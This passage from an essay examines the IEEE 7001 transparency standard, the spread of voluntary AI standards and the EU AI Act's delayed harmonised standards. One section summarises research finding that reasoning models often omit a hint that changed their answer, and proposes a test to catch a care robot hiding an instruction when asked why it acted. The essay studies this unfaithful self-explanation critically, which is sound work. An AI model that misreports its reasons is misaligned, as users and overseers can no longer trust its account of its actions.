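In the drafters' other example, an imaginary company called nextVac specifies the levels it needs while designing a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals and care homes. It chooses levels 1 and 2 for users and for the public, 3 for certifiers and investigators, and 4 for lawyers. It also has to explain why it isn't aiming higher. The cleaner has few behaviours and doesn't learn, so the company decides that logging the reasons for its actions is unnecessary. Specifying levels during design is probably the more valuable use of the standard, since adding a logger at that stage is much cheaper than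 adding one to a finished robot. The vacuum cleaner is also more transparent than the talking bear for every group except users, where they tie, which might lead a real toy company to question whether level 2 is enough.

Neither company needed to do nearly so much, because a system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for just one of the five groups. Winfield and colleagues reason that the groups' needs are independent, and that the right level depends on how much harm the system could do. Level 1 for one group might be adequate in a harmless, tightly limited use, while a safety-critical system would need far more. The standard leaves the choice of levels to an ethical risk assessment, for which they suggest BS 8611.

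Almost any robot can therefore comply. Level 1 for users requires only a manual that explains the robot's behaviour, and Winfield and colleagues observe that practically every robot comes with a user manual. They accept that simply stating that a system "is compliant with P7001" would therefore be misleading, and say that the correct description is the full set of results for the five groups. That works for an engineer or a specialist buyer, but less well for a shopper, who is much more likely to see a short claim on a box than a table of levels. BS 8611 avoids the problem by telling people not to claim compliance at all. An advantage of the low threshold is that a company with a poor result has no failed test to hide and can publish its levels honestly.

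### The limits the drafters admit

Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that the standard gives no detailed advice on how to build the features it describes. They also acknowledge that some of its higher levels needed techniques that weren't ready in 2021, including "why" and "what if" answers for ordinary users and thorough verification of systems that learn. They argue that assessing a machine-learning system is still useful because it puts the gaps on record. This is fair, although recording a gap only helps if somebody has a reason to close it.

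Transparency can also conflict with security and privacy. Secrecy is often a system's first defence against attackers, and an accurate explanation from RoboTed might reveal something private about the child who owns it. The standard has no formula for settling such conflicts and again relies on an ethical risk assessment.

Another difficulty is over-confidence. The drafters cite research in which explanations of a model made people trust it too much. They also disagreed about whether a system should interpret its own records. Raw logs are hard for laypeople to read, but the system's interpretation of them may introduce errors or bias.

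They meant IEEE 7001 to be an umbrella standard, with more precise versions for particular fields to follow as 7001.1, 7001.2 and so on. They said that these versions, and use of the standard on real systems, would be signs of success. No field-specific version has appeared so far. IEEE SA's *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2022) lists the standard as active and the working group as having no other projects.

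### Can a language model say why it did something?

When the drafters put the "why did you just do that?" function at level 3, they considered it beyond the state of the art in robotics. Large language models have since made the conversation easy. A robot that runs on one can answer almost any question about its behaviour in clear, friendly prose, and can also say what it would do if its owner fell, which is a level 4 function. But the definition of transparency requires the information to be honest, which the drafters take to mean neither false nor deceptive. With a language model, it is harder to establish that an answer is true than to produce one, and the levels do not reflect this because they treat answering as the hard part.

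Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested something close to this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They used two models that write out their reasoning before answering, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. If a model changed its answer to the hinted one, the hint had very likely influenced it, and honest reasoning would have mentioned the hint. Claude's reasoning mentioned it in about 25% of such cases and DeepSeek's in about 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

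Those percentages don't transfer directly to a care robot. The hints were artificial, both models are now old, and the researchers examined reasoning written before an answer, whereas the standard covers explanations given after an action. Those explanations could be better or worse. Still, the result weakens the case for awarding level 3 based on a good conversation. A model's explanation can sound plausible but omit the reason that made the difference, and the user has no way to notice. Since explanations can increase people's trust even when they shouldn't, a fluent one may well leave the user worse informed than a manual would.

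An assessor could adapt the experiment by putting a care robot through the same scene twice, adding only an instruction from the care home's manager the second time. If the robot then behaves differently but doesn't mention the instruction when the resident asks why, its explanation has failed. The test would catch only the influences the assessor thought to vary, so a pass would be weaker evidence than a failure. But it would check whether the explanation is honest, as the definition requires, whereas confirming that the robot has a "why" function would not.

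Accident investigators are in a better position, because a log of sensor readings, commands and movements doesn't depend on the robot's explanation of its behavior. But at level 4 the log must include reasons. If the designers fill that part with the language model's explanations of its decisions, the entries will be precise and time-stamped, but the explanations may be wrong.

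## Whether voluntary standards gained force, 2019 to 2026

BS 8611 and the IEEE 7000 series are voluntary, but in 2019 Winfield described four ways such standards might spread. A licensing authority could require compliance before it lets a safety-critical system operate, and he suggested P7001 on transparency and P7009 on fail-safe design for this role. Companies could use compliance to attract ethically aware customers. Engineers bound by a professional code of ethics could press their employers to adopt standards. Governments could require compliance in the contracts they award, which would influence a whole supply chain without any new law.

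Progress along these routes is hard to measure because there are no public datasets on who adopts which standard, as Roberts and Ziosi note in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (2025). Their study is based on 50 interviews with standards experts, who reported that few organisations were adopting international AI standards.

### Licences, marks, codes and contracts

The best evidence on licensing comes from Winfield and Studley's 2023 review of robot regulation. The standards they matched to regulators all concerned safety, such as ISO 10218 for industrial robots and ISO 21384 for drones. They listed IEEE 7001 separately, among standards that regulators and certification agencies "can" call upon, so four years after the commentary they still described this use as a possibility. IEEE 7009 came out only in 2024. A regulator who wanted to require IEEE 7001 would also have to specify levels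 of transparency, because a robot can comply with little more than a good manual.

The main attempt to create a market advantage is IEEE CertifAIEd, which grew out of the certification programme that Ryan Calo disavowed in 2018. It has since added privacy to its original three subjects. IEEE tells companies that the mark can differentiate their products. However, its press release of November 2021 singled out the City of Vienna as a partner, and a city doesn't compete for customers as a toy company does. IEEE also runs a product registry, with an annual fee for companies, and offers an "assessed" logo that falls short of full certification. Even a long registry would show only that companies had paid for a listing, whereas evidence of a market advantage would have to show that customers preferred the certified products.

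Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees saw more uptake of a rival, ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI. They thought it might make more sense to certify organisations than language models, because developers change the models so often that a certificate could soon lose its value. Roberts and Ziosi add that in some industries a dominant buyer can force its suppliers to get certified. AI companies sell to customers in every sector, so few buyers have that power over them.

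Winfield was encouraged by new professional codes from IEEE and from the ACM, a large society for computing professionals. In *Does ACM's code of ethics change ethical decision making in software development?* (2018), Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios that raised ethical problems. Telling some participants to consider the ACM code had no observed effect on their decisions compared with those of a control group.

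The scenarios were hypothetical, and the experiment could not measure the effect of working for years under a code that colleagues take seriously. It also didn't test whether developers put pressure on their employers. But Winfield's route requires a code to influence engineers before they can influence anyone else, so a null result at that first step counts against it.

Winfield named six draft standards that governments might cite when buying systems that handle sensitive data. Only four had become published standards by December 2026. IEEE has also written a standard for the purchasing process, IEEE 3119, which covers how public bodies evaluate AI vendors, negotiate contracts and monitor the results. It should help governments that already want to buy responsibly, but because it is also voluntary, it can't give other governments a reason to do so.

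### How the EU AI Act uses standards

Winfield's larger claim was that ethical standards would lead to regulation. The most important test of that claim is the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024. The Act puts duties on the makers of "high-risk" systems. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. Makers must manage risks, govern their data, keep records, provide for human oversight and make the system accurate and robust, but the Act describes these duties only in general terms.

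Harmonised standards are supposed to fill in the details. The European Commission, the EU's executive, requests a standard from a recognised European standards body. Experts appointed through national standards bodies write a draft, including an annex that links each requirement to a provision of the law. The draft then goes through a public enquiry and a vote by the national bodies. If the Commission judges the final text adequate, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

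Citation gives the standard legal effect. A company that follows a cited standard gains a "presumption of conformity", meaning that the authorities presume it complies with the matching parts of the law. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, explain that the company must still obey the law but no longer has to justify its own method in detail. It may instead use another method and prove that it works. The arrangement closely resembles the one for electrical wiring in Britain.

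The EU recognises three bodies for this purpose: CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. IEEE is not among them, so following IEEE 7001 cannot give a company the presumption of conformity. CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. It can adopt ISO and IEC standards, but these may not fit the law. The European Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for meeting the AI Act's quality management duty because the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in what they mean by "risk" and in the purpose of the management system.

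Under Winfield's definition, at least some of the new European standards are explicit ethical standards, because they support duties meant to protect people from discrimination and other violations of their rights. He was right that regulators would want standards of this kind, but they are waiting for standards from a different organisation.

### Late standards and a postponed law

The wait has been long. These are the main dates, most of them from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service updated in October 2026:

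| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for high-risk AI, due in April 2025 |
| June 2025 | With that deadline missed, the Commission renews the request and sets a new deadline of August 2025 |
| August 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the new deadline |
| Mid-2026 | The EU amends the Act and postpones the high-risk duties |
| October 2026 | CEN and CENELEC publish one standard, on quality management; the rest are still in development |
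| December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring (originally August 2026) |
| August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI built into regulated products (originally August 2027) |

The amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives the delay in preparing standards as one reason for the later dates. Publishing the quality management standard doesn't by itself create the presumption of conformity, because the Commission must also cite the standard. As of February 2026, it had not yet cited any standard for the Act.

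Winfield and Jirotka's chain ran from ethics to standards to regulation. In the EU, the law came before the standards, and the lack of standards then delayed its enforcement. This is strong evidence that regulation can depend on standards, since legislators were unwilling to enforce the duties before companies had an agreed way to meet them. When a law relies on committees that work by consensus, a slow committee can delay people's legal protection by more than a year, a drawback the commentary doesn't discuss.

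Part of the delay comes from the difficulty of standardizing AI. Bisconti and Galisai note that an AI model may give different answers to the same input, that developers keep updating it, and that the acceptable error rate depends on the use. A miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation could be disastrous in medical diagnosis. They propose general standards for methods and record-keeping, and separate standards that set thresholds for each field. The Commission also found problems when it reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. It criticized the level of detail in the requirements, the standards' structure and scope, and how they fitted together.

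If the standards fail, the Commission can write its own "common specifications". In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, although it said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment only postpones the problem, which is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. The later deadline also doesn't make the standards easier to write.

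### Who writes the standards, and who can read them

Who writes a standard matters more as the standard comes closer to law. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation of JTC 21 by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, argues that technology companies are writing the rules for their own products. Of the 143 committee members the group identified, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, as Kroet reported in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (2025). Together they made up 55% of those members. In questions to the European Commission (2025), the group put academia at 16% and civil society at 9%.

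The Commission disputes this. In its February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, it cited a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group began in March 2025. By that count, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The two figures are hard to compare because some of the independents might be people whom the campaigners would call consultants, and because the questionnaire results are on an internal platform that outsiders can't read.

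Counting participants would miss much of the imbalance. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees contrasted experts whom large technology companies pay well to spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five hours. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. A multinational can also place experts on several national committees, which helps it in ISO and IEC, where each country has one vote.

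The Commission replies that writing technical requirements takes industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of the result. It also points to the other side's influence. An association for small businesses leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness, and ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in every working group. The EU helps fund this through operating grants, which cover all their standards work and average €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for the unions. The campaigners' percentages barely reflect these positions of real influence.

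However, some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that efforts to include more people had slowed the work, because new members reopened questions on which the others had nearly agreed. The EU wants broadly representative standards quickly, but so far it has had trouble getting them quickly.

Another grievance is that people may have to pay to read rules that have legal effect, because standards bodies fund themselves partly by selling their documents. In March 2024 the EU's top court found an "overriding public interest" in disclosing harmonised standards, in a case brought by two non-profit organisations, Euronews (2024) reported. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) report in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* that ISO and IEC responded with a legal challenge, and they think the dispute leaves the business model of harmonised standards in doubt.

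The most fundamental objection is that some of these questions aren't technical. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) contrasts earlier harmonised standards, on matters like machine safety or chemicals in toys, with the AI Act, the first law to use them for fundamental rights and fairness. A common American test for discrimination checks whether one group's selection rate is at least four-fifths of the most favoured group's. One interviewee told Roberts and Ziosi that a system built to that rule would be illegal in Britain. Measurement can't settle which country's idea of fairness is better. An ISO/IEC report on bias avoids the issue by treating bias as a special case of inaccuracy, and doesn't deal directly with fairness.

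In their case for standards, Bisconti and Galisai partly answer this by arguing that a duty to manage risk remains a general principle until someone breaks it down into tasks and checks. Winfield makes a very similar argument, that principles are not practice. A committee is well qualified to specify what a company must measure and record, but much less entitled to decide how much unfairness is acceptable. The European standards will be easier to defend if they leave that decision to legislators and courts.

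### The Ombudsman's request

Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the committee's minutes, working documents and members' affiliations made public, and it wanted consultants to name their clients. The Commission had earlier refused to publish minutes, citing data protection and copyright, according to the Ombudsman's letter opening the inquiry.

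The Commission replied that the 2024 judgment covers standards only once they are cited and become part of EU law, and that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It added that ordinary conflict-of-interest rules would exclude the AI companies whose expertise the committee needs. CEN and CENELEC said in an attached statement that their rules keep working documents internal, but that anyone can comment on a finished draft during the public enquiry. They also mentioned a website and a newsletter on inclusiveness with about 500 subscribers.

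The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration, according to the summary of her decision in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). Anjinho accepted that the Commission supervises the standards bodies, reviews the substance of their standards before approving them, and is working to involve more of civil society. But she encouraged it to use the means it has to make the bodies more open. She made this request public two days later in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

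This is a modest result for the campaigners, though they won some support on secrecy. The Commission's argument about conflicts of interest justifies letting AI companies take part, but not hiding which experts work for them. The rules may change in any case, because the Commission has proposed a new regulation to replace the EU's 2012 law on standardisation (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*).

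### Robots in private homes

Winfield and Studley found that no regulator covers robots in private homes, such as care robots, robot toys, vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers, so there is none to give standards force there. They also found that no agency is responsible for investigating accidents in homes, although they expect accidents to be much more likely with robots that work close to people than with industrial ones.

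The finding is a little too broad for products that are already under suspicion. Mortimer reported that the British government looked into an AI toy bunny in 2026, so officials can act on products already on sale. Investigating a particular accident in a home is different. If a real talking bear had the data logger recommended for RoboTed and hurt a child there, it isn't clear whose job it would be to read the log.

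### Standards for the most advanced AI

The most capable AI models present a different problem because standards take so long to develop. Roberts and Ziosi report that an ISO standard takes between 18 and 36 months, and IEEE 7001 took about five years. Their study focuses on bias in large language models. Researchers know a good deal about correcting bias in a system that sorts job applicants, because they can count who gets an interview. But a language model produces text for many purposes, so researchers have no single outcome to count, and there is much less agreement on what a standard should require.

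Roberts and Ziosi conclude that traditional standards bodies should handle well-established, "trailing-edge" issues and mostly write standards for processes and management. Faster organisations, such as government AI safety institutes and the industry consortium MLCommons, would handle "leading-edge" technical details, such as the latest tests for models, in partnership with the standards bodies. This division of labour is sensible, but it gives much of the most important work to groups with less formal procedures and, for consortia, closer ties to the companies. Interviewees also said that OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI were largely absent from the traditional committees.

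EU practice has so far followed a similar division. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Instead, it points their makers to a code of practice, which doesn't carry the presumption of conformity.

### Use and trust

Winfield ends the commentary by calling standards a "trust technology" and doubting that people will trust robots and AI, or accept them widely, unless ethical standards exist. Trust and acceptance have since turned out to be quite separate.

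Nicole Gillespie and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a 2025 study from the University of Melbourne and KPMG. Of those surveyed, 66% said they used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. In the 17 countries the team had also surveyed before the release of ChatGPT, trust had fallen as use grew.

If acceptance means use, Winfield was wrong about AI. Most of the people surveyed were already using it regularly before the Commission had cited a single standard for the AI Act, and too few organizations had adopted the voluntary standards to explain this. Robots may be different, because trying a chatbot carries little risk, while an elderly woman needs much better reasons to rely on a care robot to notice when she falls.

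The figures on trust fit his prediction better, since ethical standards had not taken hold and most people were unwilling to trust AI. They don't show that standards would increase trust. A direct test would offer people the same product with and without evidence that it met a standard, then measure how much they trusted it and how trustworthy it was. The second measurement matters because over-trust was one of the hazards in the RoboTed assessment, and a mark that made parents trust a talking bear without making it safer would increase that hazard.
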